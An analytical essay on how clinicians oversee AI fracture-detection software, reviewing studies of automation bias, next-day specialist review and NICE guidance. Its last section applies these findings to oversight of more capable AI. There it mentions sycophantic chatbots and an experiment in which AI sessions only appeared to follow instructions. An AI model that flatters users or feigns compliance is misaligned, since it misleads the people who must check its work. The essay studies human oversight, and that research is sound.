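Heatmaps do badly by this standard. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 12 UK radiographers each read 18 arm, hand and shoulder examinations. They saw the images first, then the heatmaps, then the AI's diagnosis. On images where they had found an abnormality, they disagreed entirely with the heatmap in 66 of 144 readings (46%) and agreed fully in only 32. Yet their majority diagnosis matched the AI's on 26 of the 30 examinations, so they often thought the heatmap marked the wrong place even when they agreed with the diagnosis.

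A bad heatmap is weak evidence that the AI's diagnosis is wrong. The diagnosis was in dispute on 13% of examinations, and the heatmap was bad in 46% of readings. Roughly calculated, even if every disputed diagnosis came with a bad heatmap, fewer than 30% of bad heatmaps would accompany a disputed diagnosis. A reader who rejected the AI's result whenever its heatmap looked wrong would mostly reject correct results.

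These radiographers rarely said the AI would change their minds. They answered "yes" in two of 216 cases and "maybe" in 35. The study can't be used to calculate how often they caught the AI's errors, because the researchers treated the radiographers' own majority view as the correct diagnosis. If most of them made the same mistake as the AI, the study counted both as right. The radiographers also disagreed with one another quite often, particularly on the six examinations that all 12 read.

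A larger chest X-ray experiment in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice. Each of 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight cases with simulated AI advice that was usually wrong on two. Some saw a box around the part of the image that supposedly led to the advice, and others saw a typical X-ray of the disease the AI had named.

| | Box on the image | Example of the disease |
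|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes helped physicians accept correct advice, and accept it faster, but didn't help them reject wrong advice. The small difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. Physicians spent barely longer on wrong advice than on correct advice, so most of them probably didn't notice the errors. No group read without AI or without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

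One of the eight patients had a broken rib. When the AI identified the fracture, 45 of 70 physicians shown a box and 42 of 91 shown an example diagnosed it correctly. When the AI reported a lung nodule instead, only 8 of 58 physicians in the two groups found the fracture. Checking the AI's explanation couldn't have helped them find it, because the explanation concerned a different part of the image.

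Written reasoning has given similar results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), gave 101 American radiologists 20 CT and MRI cases. Some of the radiologists also had advice from GPT-4, a language model far weaker than today's. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its answer with little or no explanation. The team concludes that the reasoning helped radiologists identify mistakes.

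The data on wrong advice don't support that conclusion well. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain answer. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly when the AI was right, and the step-by-step answers were also right slightly more often (80% of cases, compared with 75%). A third group saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses and followed a wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities. However, the AI got partly different cases wrong in each format, so differences between the cases may explain some of this gap.

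Other research is just as mixed. Of 13 studies counted in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. The effect may depend largely on what the reader can check. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, one type of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions and find local errors, but it didn't let them judge the logic that turned those lesions into a stage.

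Software can also offer evidence without giving a verdict. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) asked 16 orthopaedic specialists and residents to look for fractures on 18 spine X-rays. After each first answer, the software showed two similar past X-rays with the same diagnosis and one with the opposite diagnosis. The doctors changed 16 of 288 answers, correcting 11 errors and introducing five. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which could be due to chance. Withholding a verdict kept the doctors from copying a wrong one, but also from benefiting from a right one. The residents rated the examples as more useful than the specialists did, but no resident became more accurate.

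The Oxford wrist study should directly test AI explanations in fracture detection. Its ISRCTN entry describes a simple display that gives only the AI's diagnosis, and a fuller one that adds the AI's confidence, comments on image quality and a heatmap. The software records which parts of the fuller display clinicians open and for how long. Each X-ray appears in only one display, so the two displays will be tested on different cases, though the unaided readings will help the researchers adjust for this. If clinicians do better or worse with the fuller display, it will still be hard to tell which part of it was responsible.

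### The price of reading first

Seeing the AI result straight away can save time. *AI helps radiologists and non-specialists detect fractures on X-rays*, in Health Imaging, reports that readers in a fracture experiment by Guermazi and colleagues were 6.3 seconds faster per patient with AI. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a similar gain in speed but no gain in accuracy. A clinician who must finish an unaided reading first loses most of this saving. For a nurse with 20 X-rays in a shift, saving 6.3 seconds on each comes to about two minutes.

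Reading the image before seeing the AI result does not necessarily take longer overall. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups, although their speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a difference of more than a minute. But recording an extra answer is a nuisance in a busy department, and a hurried clinician could enter "no fracture" every time just to reveal the AI result, which would add a delay without producing an independent reading.

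The higher catch rate alone is a weak reason to accept these drawbacks, because it was uncertain and clinicians also rejected more correct results. A stronger reason is that first readings let a hospital count how often clinicians change a right reading to a wrong one after seeing the AI result, and check whether they still find fractures on their own. The hospital could collect first readings for a random tenth of X-rays. A department that sees 30 fractures a day would sample about three. If the software missed 10% of fractures, the sample would include roughly 110 of its misses a year, each with a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the result.

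## Live use in emergency departments and next-day review

When a nurse accepts a wrong "negative" result from the software and sends a patient home with a broken wrist, a specialist may still catch the mistake the next day. Oversight therefore has four steps: the software marks the image, the first reader decides on treatment, the specialist checks the diagnosis, and someone has to reach the patient if the diagnosis was wrong. The harm from an error the nurse accepts depends on how soon the specialist reads the X-ray and whether the specialist has seen the same AI output.

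### What a second reading can recover

Suppose the software leaves 100 fractures unmarked, and the first reader finds 60 of them but misses the other 40. There is little data on how many of those 40 a specialist would find, but the mammogram experiment by Taib and colleagues gives a rough idea. Its readers found about 70% of the cancers the software had missed when they couldn't see its output, and about 40% when they could. At those rates, a specialist would find 28 of the 40 fractures without seeing the software's output, and 16 after seeing it.

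Delay in finding a fracture also matters, so the table below weights harm by delay, using invented weights. A fracture that nobody finds counts as one unit of harm, one found after two weeks as 0.5, and one found the next day as 0.1.

| Second reading of the 40 patients | Fractures found | Still missed | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Next day, without AI output | 28 | 12 | 15 |
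| Next day, with AI output | 16 | 24 | 26 |
| Two weeks later, without AI output | 28 | 12 | 26 |

On these assumptions, showing the specialist the software's output does as much harm as delaying an independent reading by two weeks. Even when reading independently, real specialists would probably find fewer than 70% of the fractures that both the software and a nurse missed, because those fractures are harder than average to spot. The table also leaves out a benefit of the output, which can alert the specialist to a fracture that the software marked and the nurse wrongly dismissed. A specialist who read the image before opening the output could get this benefit and still search independently.

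Hospitals also use the second reading to count the first reader's mistakes. In the example, a hospital whose specialists read independently would record 28 missed fractures, while one whose specialists saw the AI's output would record 16. The second hospital would look safer, although its first readers had made the same 40 errors and twice as many patients remained untreated.

### Every second day in Leipzig

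*Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* (Deffaa, Pape and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the software in live use at Leipzig's university hospital. From April to September 2025, the hospital switched on Milvue's TechCare Kids every second day for children who had limb X-rays between 16:30 and 07:30. Junior surgical residents with three months' to four years' experience read the images and decided on treatment. They could phone a consultant for help. The next day, at least two paediatric radiologists reviewed every examination, and the hospital recalled children whose diagnosis needed correcting.

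Of 1,515 eligible children, 667 took part, and 296 of them had a fracture.

| Outcome | Without AI (405 children) | With AI (262 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis revised the next day | 35 (8.6%) | 15 (5.7%) |
| Treatment changed as a result | 8 (2.0%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Resident consulted a senior doctor | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| Resident's average confidence | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Median stay in the department | 2.3 hours | 2.4 hours |

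The risk ratio for a revised diagnosis, which is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.66. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 1.19, which is consistent with anything from 63% fewer revisions with AI to 19% more. At the rate without AI, the 262 children would have had about 23 revisions instead of 15, so the apparent benefit is about eight fewer revisions. The result for treatment changes is even less certain, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.53. Confidence, consultations and length of stay did not differ significantly.

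The study was too small to reliably detect a fall from 8.6% to 5.7%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the team would have needed about 1,230 children in each group, nearly four times as many as it had. In a second analysis, which started with no assumption about whether AI helps, Deffaa and colleagues put the probability that it had reduced revisions at 86%. This is encouraging, but there is still about a one-in-seven chance that the software did nothing or made things worse.

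Server failures made the groups unequal. Hard-drive faults, accidental shutdowns and firewall problems kept the software offline on about 16 days, and the team counted examinations on those days as non-AI, as its protocol required. The failures were unrelated to the patients, so they probably caused little bias. But if several happened in the same weeks, the non-AI group contains extra children from those weeks, when the residents on duty or the typical injuries may have been different. Counting those days as AI days would have measured how much a hospital gains from software that sometimes breaks down, which is also useful to know.

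Two other features of the design could have affected the result. The residents knew which days had AI, and more than half of the eligible families did not take part, so the children enrolled on the two kinds of day may have differed. The software stored its marked images in the hospital's ordinary archive, and the paper doesn't mention hiding them from the radiologists who reviewed the diagnoses. If the radiologists looked at them, some mistakes they shared with the residents on AI days may have gone unrecorded.

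The totals can't show how many AI errors the residents caught. The paper gives the software's accuracy as 95.1%, but the software's sensitivity and specificity imply about 94%. At 94%, it would have been wrong on about 15 of the 262 examinations. The residents' diagnoses also needed revision in 15, so they could have accepted all or nearly all of the AI's errors and made no others, or caught every AI error and made 15 of their own.

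Deffaa and colleagues doubt that a larger study would be worth the effort at a university hospital, where few errors change a child's treatment, though they think hospitals with fewer specialists might benefit more from the software. Their doubt is reasonable for their own department, which has daily specialist review, but their data don't establish that the benefit is small. If the drop in treatment changes, from 2.0% to 0.4%, were real, 16 fewer of every 1,000 children would need their treatment corrected.

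### Nights without a radiologist

A study at an orthopaedic hospital in Milan had a much larger sample and far fewer recorded errors. In *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs*, Albano, Vignati and colleagues (2026) studied night shifts when orthopaedists with 5 to 30 years' experience read X-rays with no radiologist in the building. A radiologist reviewed the images the next morning, and any disagreement went into a register. The hospital introduced BoneView in February 2025, and the team compared the five months before with the five months after.

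| | Before BoneView | With BoneView |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with X-rays | 13,813 | 14,842 |
| Recalls | 31 (0.22%) | 27 (0.18%) |
| Recalls for a missed fracture | 16 (0.12%) | 13 (0.09%) |
| Patients whose management changed | 9 (0.065%) | 7 (0.047%) |

The percentages in the last row are recalculated because the paper's figures, 0.0006% and 0.0005%, are about a hundred times too low. Someone probably put a percent sign after a proportion (9 ÷ 13,813 is 0.00065). The correct rates are about 65 and 47 patients per 100,000. The orthopaedists had already planned any surgery the patients needed.

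With only 16 such patients in ten months, chance could easily explain the difference. The ratio of the two rates is 0.72, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.3 to 1.9. To detect a real fall of this size, the hospital would need about 270,000 patients in each period, or more than seven years per period at its present volume. The two periods also covered different seasons. Albano and colleagues conclude that their results don't support using the tool on orthopaedic night shifts, but they call the study underpowered.

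The hospital's error rate is surprisingly low. Even if only one patient in five had a fracture, 16 misses would be about 0.6% of fractures, compared with the 3% to 10% that NICE cites. The orthopaedists were specialists in injuries, and the hospital sends its most seriously injured patients elsewhere, which may partly explain the low rate. Some errors may also be missing from the register, because it could include only those that the radiologist noticed and wrote down.

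After February, the radiologist could see BoneView's boxes too. Albano and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular but argue that it doesn't weaken the study, because radiologists are more sensitive with AI. But this means the two periods were judged by different standards. A radiologist with AI might find more of the orthopaedists' mistakes, which would raise the number of recalls, or might share BoneView's mistakes, which would lower it. The boxes did influence some decisions. Three patients, all with suspected fractures highlighted by BoneView, came back for extra X-ray views in the second period, compared with none in the first.

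### A result that arrives late

Live studies also have to establish whether clinicians look at the software's results. Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, studied RBfracture at the emergency departments in Kolding and Vejle, Denmark. The result appeared 6 to 23 minutes after the X-ray reached the image archive, with an average of eight minutes. If a clinician already had the X-ray open, the boxes didn't appear until the clinician closed and reopened it.

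A nurse who opens the image immediately will therefore read it without AI and may have decided on treatment before the boxes are available. This resembles the read-first workflow in the previous section, except that nothing prompts the nurse to go back and compare. Of 56 staff who answered a survey, 38 read X-rays daily but only 17 used the software daily. The most common reason for not using it was the delay, which 21 people mentioned, and 14 said they didn't trust the result.

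Most of the staff still liked the software. Forty-eight were satisfied with it as decision support, and 38 trusted it to detect fractures correctly. Fifty-four said they felt more confident when it marked a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident ruling one out when it marked nothing. Jul and colleagues find this difference surprising because developers usually design such software to avoid misses. But caution about negative results is sensible when a clinician already suspects a fracture, and it should protect against errors of omission if people behave as they say they do.

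Senior staff in both departments review the previous day's X-rays at a conference and can change a patient's treatment. They changed treatment for 7.7% of patients in February 2023, before the hospital had the software, 8.4% in February 2024, when it ran outside office hours, and 8.5% in February 2025, when it ran all day. These differences could easily be due to chance. The hospital didn't log who had opened the AI result, and the conference changed some treatments for reasons other than a misread X-ray. If the software could prevent a third of these changes but clinicians opened its results for only 40% of patients, the rate would fall from 7.7% to 6.7%, a difference too small for this study to detect.

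Radiologists can read faster and feel more confident with AI without becoming more accurate. In *Real-world clinical impact of three commercial AI algorithms on musculoskeletal radiography interpretation* (Prucker, Lemke and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read 1,037 adult examinations from early 2025, first alone and then with BoneView, Rayvolve and RBfracture, with 14 days between readings. With AI, their median reading times fell from 34 and 30 seconds to between 21 and 26, and they rated their confidence as very good or excellent more often, particularly with BoneView. Their accuracy didn't change significantly. One had an AUC of 96.5% alone and 96.3% to 96.5% with AI, and the other went from 95.4% to 96.0%.

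The radiologists always read the images without AI first, so some of the extra speed and confidence may have come from seeing the same images again. One of them recommended fewer CT scans with AI, 22 or 23 compared with 33 without it. This saves money if the scans were unnecessary, but it also removes a later check on the diagnosis.

These radiologists had little to gain from the software because they were much more accurate than it was. Luiken and colleagues tested the three products, apparently on the same patients, and found AUCs of 77.2% to 84.9%. If both studies used the same reference diagnoses and calculated AUC as the average of sensitivity and specificity, the radiologists corrected at least 73% of Rayvolve's errors and 82% of RBfracture's, with misses and false alarms weighted equally. So readers can correct most of the software's errors even when using it doesn't improve their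 average accuracy.

### A trial that switches the software on and off

SAMURAI-fracture, the trial that Novak and colleagues describe, should settle some questions the smaller studies couldn't. It covers emergency departments and minor injury units in four English hospital trusts, which the researchers have grouped into three clusters. Each cluster starts with RBfracture on or off, chosen at random, and then switches every month for six months. Recruitment began in January 2026, with a target of 45,000 patients, and the protocol published in August described it as ongoing.

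The main outcome is the share of patients who have an unnecessary healthcare contact because of a wrong diagnosis. Such a contact could be a fracture clinic appointment for an unbroken bone, or a phone call or second visit because of a missed fracture. The researchers want to be able to detect a drop in this share from 5.5% to 4.0%. They will also record treatment errors, length of stay, costs, X-rays that the software fails to process, and patients' and clinicians' experiences.

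Switching every month lets the researchers compare each hospital with itself and reduces the effect of seasons, which the Milan study couldn't do. Clinicians might learn from the boxes and read differently the next month without them, so the statistical model includes a term for this carry-over. The software version stays the same throughout.

However, the trial isn't designed to measure catch rates, and its reference standard would distort them. That standard is the specialist's ordinary report, and specialists can see the software's output. No independent panel will review disputed cases. In the earlier example, the software missed 100 fractures, the first reader caught 60, and a specialist who saw the AI output found 16 of the other 40. The remaining 24 patients would count as having no fracture. The researchers would then know of only 76 AI misses, and the first reader's apparent catch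 rate would be 60 out of 76, or 79%, instead of the true 60%. With an independent specialist, it would be 60 out of 88, or 68%, which is still too high.

The same problem could make the software look better on the main outcome. If specialists overlook more unmarked fractures in the months with AI, hospitals will recall fewer patients in those months. The trial partly guards against this by counting return visits during the 30-day follow-up, when patients who are still in pain may come back. The protocol cites the specialist's report as a protection against automation bias, but the specialist is exposed to the same bias.

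The trial also won't show how often clinicians give up a correct reading, because they don't record a diagnosis before the boxes appear. The researchers could learn more by later running the software on the X-rays from the months without it, as Gurabi and colleagues did in Budapest. That would show how often unaided clinicians find fractures that the software misses. The researchers could also ask specialists to read a random sample of X-rays from the AI months without seeing the boxes.

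### NICE's conditions

NICE published its guidance on fracture software in January 2025 and has since renumbered it as HealthTech guidance 739 without changing the recommendations. NICE requires evidence to be gathered on the four permitted products, which must also have regulatory approval, including clearance under the health service's own standards for digital technology. The companies must report to NICE every year, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if they don't meet the conditions. A fifth product, Qure.ai's qMSK, is for research only.

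After two years, the companies have to submit their evidence, and NICE will decide whether hospitals can adopt the products routinely. If the two years run from publication, they end in January 2027. Hospitals also need a local protocol for when clinicians disagree with the software. NICE suggests that clinicians could interpret the X-ray before they view the software's result, to reduce over-reliance and loss of skill.

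The low risk rating depends partly on the specialist's report, which NICE's committee described as a safety net for fractures the software misses. The reasoning is sound if the specialist reads the image independently, but the guidance doesn't require independent reading.

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* describes the ideal reference standard as a panel of experts who work without AI but have the patient's clinical information. SAMURAI-fracture will supply much of the evidence NICE wants on recalls and referrals, but it will not supply a reference standard of this kind.

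The plan also recommends measuring the accuracy of the software alone as a lower bound. Clinicians who check its results properly should do better than this, so the comparison could reveal a drift towards automation bias. In Leipzig, residents were right on 91.1% of examinations without AI and 93.9% with it. The second figure is about the same as the software's, but the residents were already nearly that accurate without it, so the match isn't strong evidence of copying.

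### Should hospitals keep the next-day reading?

In *Why orthopedic urgent care clinics are replacing the next-day physician over-read*, Pauline Beaumel of AZmed, which makes Rayvolve, discusses American clinics where physician assistants and nurse practitioners read X-rays and a physician or radiologist checks them the next day. Beaumel argues that software can give a second opinion before the patient leaves. Despite the title, Beaumel would keep the next-day reading, but as a routine audit instead of a safety net.

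The strongest argument is that emergency departments often learn of an error after the patient has left. Beaumel cites a study of important disagreements over emergency scans in which this happened with 68% of patients. Most next-day readings also find nothing important. In another study she cites, emergency doctors and radiologists disagreed on 1,044 of 16,111 X-rays (6.5%), but only about 0.1% of the X-rays led to a patient returning for treatment. At that rate, a clinic that reads 50 X-rays a day would have about one such patient every 20 days.

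Her case for relying on AI rests largely on an experiment in which it reduced the misses of less specialised readers by 61%. Suppose those readers would miss 100 fractures without AI, and an independent specialist would find 70% of whatever they missed:

| Checks | Fractures still missed |
|---|---|
| First reader alone | 100 |
| First reader with AI | 39 |
| First reader, then specialist | 30 |
| First reader with AI, then specialist without AI | 12 |

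The software prevents 61 patients from going home with an undetected fracture, which a specialist's next-day reading can't do. But dropping the specialist from a clinic that already uses AI would raise the final number of misses from 12 to 39. The specialist's benefit would be smaller if, as is likely, the specialist found fewer than 70% of those 39.

The case for dropping the second reading is stronger where that reading comes very late. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that software in the UK should report normal chest X-rays without a human reader unless a clinician asks for one. It cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. If a fracture report takes that long, the bone may have healed badly before the report arrives. But hospitals could instead keep the second reading and use the software to decide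 which X-rays a specialist should read first.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI boosts clinical workflow in Norwegian hospital group* reports that BoneView didn't save radiologists at the Vestre Viken hospitals much time, but did benefit patients and other staff. The radiographer Line Tveiten told Antonopoulos, who covered the project for RSNA, that the software could potentially be used autonomously in selected examinations, but warned that patients with other suspected injuries still need a consultation. A later evaluation at one of the hospitals, which AuntMinnieEurope also covered, found the software accurate but concluded that radiographers may be crucial in preventing wrong decisions when it fails.

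Removing the next-day reading would also remove most of the evidence on whether removing it was safe. The Leipzig, Milan and Danish studies all used it to find first readers' mistakes. Without it, Leipzig would have had no record of its 50 revised diagnoses, and its recall rate would have fallen to zero. Some patients with missed fractures would return in pain, but NICE's experts point out that others may go to a family doctor or physiotherapist, and the emergency department might never hear about them.

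Auditing a sample of X-rays would preserve some of this information, but the sample would have to be large. At the rate Beaumel cites, a clinic that rechecked a tenth of its 50 daily X-rays would find an error serious enough to bring a patient back about once every 200 working days, so it would need about 2,000 working days to find ten. Ten such clinics could find that many in about 200 working days by pooling their results, provided that the specialists read the sample without seeing the software's marks.

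## What fracture reading implies for overseeing more capable AI

A clinic that audits a sample of its X-rays can find out how often its nurses accept wrong AI results. An organisation that uses AI to write software or analyse accounts also relies on people to catch mistakes, but it often has nothing like the next-day reading or the CT scan to check them against. One could therefore treat fracture reading as evidence about human oversight in general, and argue that if clinicians accept AI errors in a task that is so easy to check, people who review harder work will accept more.

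### An unusually easy case

Several things favour the clinician who checks fracture software:

| Condition | Fracture reading | Work by more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer do the task alone? | Usually, with about 81% accuracy in the pooled experiments | Not always |
| How much is there to check? | A label and a few boxes | Sometimes days of skilled work |
| When does the truth emerge? | Often within days, at most after weeks of follow-up | Perhaps months later, or never |
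| Does the output adapt to the reviewer? | No, everyone gets the same boxes for the same X-ray | Chatbots often adapt answers to the user's views |

The last row refers to sycophancy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes it as giving answers that match a user's stated preferences instead of the facts. A nurse who doubts a fracture can't get BoneView to remove its box by saying so.

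The argument depends on three assumptions that are each only partly true: that clinicians leave many AI errors uncorrected, that the conditions in the table help them, and that nothing about harder work makes up for reviewers losing those conditions.

The share of AI errors that clinicians correct varies enormously. From FRACT-AI's published totals, we can be sure only that readers caught at least 3% of the fractures BoneView missed, whereas the two Munich radiologists probably corrected at least 82% of RBfracture's errors. Many of the discouraging results come from students and trainees, or from people reading X-rays on their phones with a poor program, and specialists in several studies corrected most of the software's errors. But skill doesn't fully protect readers from being misled. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026)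 cites an analysis of mammogram readers in which software lowered sensitivity by 14.5 percentage points among the six who were best at telling cancer from healthy tissue, while raising it by 1.6 points among those who were worst.

There is reasonable evidence that people oversee AI better when they can do the task alone, since wrong AI results misled qualified radiographers less than students. Having less to check probably helps too. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The truth emerges quickly in fracture reading, but this helps clinicians less than the table implies, because the specialist's report may never reach the nurse who made the mistake. Short output also has a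 drawback, because when the software marks nothing, there is no reasoning to check. A 20-page analysis gives a reviewer many chances to notice that two figures are inconsistent.

Harder work can also be easier to verify. Reading an X-ray is largely a matter of perception, and if two people disagree about a faint line, neither can prove the other wrong by looking again. A programmer can run AI-written code to see whether it works, and a mathematician can use a small, trusted program to check every step of a formal proof. But somebody still has to decide what to test or prove. A program that calculates drug doses might pass 200 tests, all for adults, and still calculate too high a dose for a child.

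The argument from fracture reading is therefore strongest for long pieces of work that nobody can test and that the reviewer couldn't have done, such as a forecast of how a new policy will affect hospital waiting times. It is weak for a program with good tests. Even where it is strong, it indicates only that people will probably catch a smaller share of errors. Nobody can calculate from the fracture data whether a catch rate of 60% would fall to 50% or to 5%.

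### Fewer errors and less to catch

More capable AI also makes fewer mistakes on any given task, which may matter more to the outcome than how well people check. Let *e* be the share of cases on which the AI is wrong and *c* the catch rate. The share of cases with an uncorrected AI error is then:

e × (1 − c)

Suppose fracture software is wrong on 15% of cases and clinicians catch 60% of its errors, which leaves an uncorrected error in 6% of cases. A later version is wrong on only 1% of cases, but clinicians have come to trust it and catch just 10% of its errors. That leaves an uncorrected error in 0.9% of cases.

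| Per 1,000 cases | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 150 | 10 |
| Errors that clinicians correct | 90 | 1 |
| Errors that remain | 60 | 9 |
| Cases to check before observing 30 AI errors | 200 | 3,000 |

A hospital that tracks only the accuracy of final diagnoses would see a large improvement, and most patients would be better off. They would be better off even if clinicians caught none of the later version's errors, because it makes only ten.

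The clinicians may by then be doing more harm than good, since they also overrule some correct results. If *r* is the share of correct results that they wrongly reject, checking improves average accuracy only as long as:

r < e × c ÷ (1 − e)

To break even, reviewers can reject at most about 10.6% of the earlier version's correct results and 0.1%, or one in 990, of the later version's. The veterinary radiologists who read each image before seeing the AI's result rejected about 6% of its correct findings. People would presumably reject fewer from a better program, but to break even with the later version they would have to reject about a sixtieth as many.

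The falling catch rate matters most if the remaining errors are severe. The table counts all errors equally, but total harm would rise if each of the nine remaining errors did more than 6.7 times as much harm as each of the earlier 60. This could happen if the new version stopped missing cracked fingers but still missed hip fractures.

It also matters whether the errors are systematic. Suppose one patient in 100 has a particular elbow fracture, and the later version misses it every time but makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy is still 99%. If clinicians catch 10% of its errors, 90% of the patients with this fracture go home without a diagnosis. With the earlier version, only 6% of them would have, if its errors were spread evenly. Bengio and colleagues point out that many organisations rely on the same few general-purpose models, so a single fault can affect all of them at once. Separately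 developed models may also share weaknesses, in which case a second AI's opinion wouldn't help much.

Rarer errors are also harder to study. A nurse who reads 20 X-rays a shift would encounter 30 AI errors in about ten shifts with the earlier version and 150 with the later one, and somebody would have to establish the true diagnosis in every case. Even then, 30 errors would give only a rough estimate of the nurse's catch rate. The true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 77% if the nurse caught 18 of them, or from 2% to 27% if the nurse caught three.

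One way round this is to run what Bengio and colleagues call reliance drills, which test whether an organisation's staff rely on AI too much. A hospital could deliberately alter some AI results and see who notices, provided that it revealed the changes before anyone treated the patients. But planting 30 errors among 300 cases would make the error rate at least 10%, and staff might be more alert than they are at 1%. Keeping the rate near 1% would again take about 3,000 cases, though the hospital would still save a lot of work because it would already know which results it had altered.

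The drop in the catch rate from 60% to 10% is an assumption, and the fracture experiments didn't vary the software's accuracy to see how readers respond. There are reasons to expect some decline. Bengio and colleagues report that people's early experience with a system strongly influences how they use it later. They also cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% within months of its introduction, though they say such findings need further support. If the same happened to fracture readers, they would gradually lose some of their ability to find fractures without AI.

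### The cost of checking long tasks

Participants in FRACT-AI took about 43 seconds to read each case. Other AI systems now do work that would take a person days. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for publicly available models.

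If the only way to check a 27-hour task were to repeat it, one check would take as long as reading about 2,260 X-rays. To observe 30 failures at a 50% success rate, a reviewer would have to check about 60 tasks, which would take 1,620 hours. At a 99% success rate, the reviewer would have to check 3,000 tasks, which would take 81,000 hours, or roughly 45 years of full-time work.

METR's 27-hour tasks have checkable answers, so nobody has to repeat them to find out whether the model succeeded. Where there is no such answer, a reviewer would probably check only part of the work. Suppose a report has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the reviewer has time to check ten chosen at random. The wrong step has a 10% chance of being among them, and the reviewer still has to recognise the mistake, so even a reviewer with no automation bias would catch it at most 10% of the time. A reviewer who knows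 which steps are most likely to go wrong can do better.

### Judging work that the reviewer couldn't do

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI whose work is too difficult or extensive for them to judge unaided. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate AI agents together with the people who oversee them. It summarises earlier findings that a person and an AI working together don't reliably outperform the better of the two working alone, and that compulsory oversight can create false assurance if the reviewers can't do the checking.

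*The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports a small experiment showing that reviewers can do badly when they see only what the AI wrote. Ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of AI sessions and judged whether the AI had really followed its instructions, partly followed them or only appeared to. The volunteers agreed little more than they would have by chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 responses in which the AI had complied.

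This isn't automation bias, because people who distrusted every response would also have recognised none of the 15, and they would have caught every violation. The researchers made the task hard on purpose, and the text may not have contained the answer. If an AI is told to open every file before summarising them, its summary may look the same whether or not it did, but a log of its actions would show this in seconds.

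*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues, by contrast, that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Three economists or quantitative social scientists with doctorate-level training assessed the results of 280 runs without knowing which version of the system had produced each one. They judged whether each study was feasible, whether its design could credibly identify cause and effect, and whether its results were consistent. They agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.67.

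In one version of the system, a human lead investigator could refuse to approve a study after finding a flaw in its design. The researchers counted this as a success because the unreliable claim went no further. That makes sense as a measure of safety, but an investigator who rejected every study would have a perfect record. To judge how well the investigator told good studies from bad, researchers would also need to count the sound studies the investigator rejected, just as fracture researchers need to count the correct marks that readers reject.

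An organisation can use the AI's confidence to decide which cases people see, instead of asking them to check everything. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tried this with fact-checking, using a threshold that left 280 examples for people to rate. The raters also had help from an AI assistant in eight forms, each showing a different part of its output. The assistant's confidence figures were fairly accurate, and the researchers repeatedly warned the raters that its summaries and evidence could mislead them.

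Sending reviewers only the uncertain cases increases the share of errors among the cases they see. Suppose an AI is wrong on ten of 1,000 cases, and eight of those errors are among the 100 cases it is least confident about. Reviewers who see only those 100 will find an error in about one case in 12, and will need to check about 375 cases, rather than 3,000, to see 30 errors. But they will miss the other two errors, which the AI made with more confidence. In the online fracture experiment by Rainey and colleagues, the program gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence, and a system that sent only uncertain cases to reviewers would never have shown it to them.

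Even when no single expert can say what the right answer is, several may be able to say what it isn't. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such partial judgements. Suppose that each patient has one of five diseases, each belonging to a different specialty. For every patient, the researchers ask one specialist, chosen at random from the four whose disease the patient doesn't have, and that specialist can only rule out his or her own disease. If the AI has named a wrong disease, there is one chance in four that the specialist rules out that very answer. With *k* possible diseases, the AI's accuracy is therefore:

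accuracy = 1 − (k − 1) × share of the AI's answers that specialists rule out

If the specialists rule out 2.5% of the AI's answers, and that is a quarter of its wrong ones, the AI is wrong on about 10% of patients. With 1,000 patients, this estimate has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, compared with two if somebody knew every diagnosis, so it takes about four times as many patients to be equally precise. The method also does little for the individual patient, because three-quarters of the wrong answers go unchallenged. An organisation could use it to learn how often an AI is wrong in a field that nobody fully understands, but would still need another way to find most of the errors.

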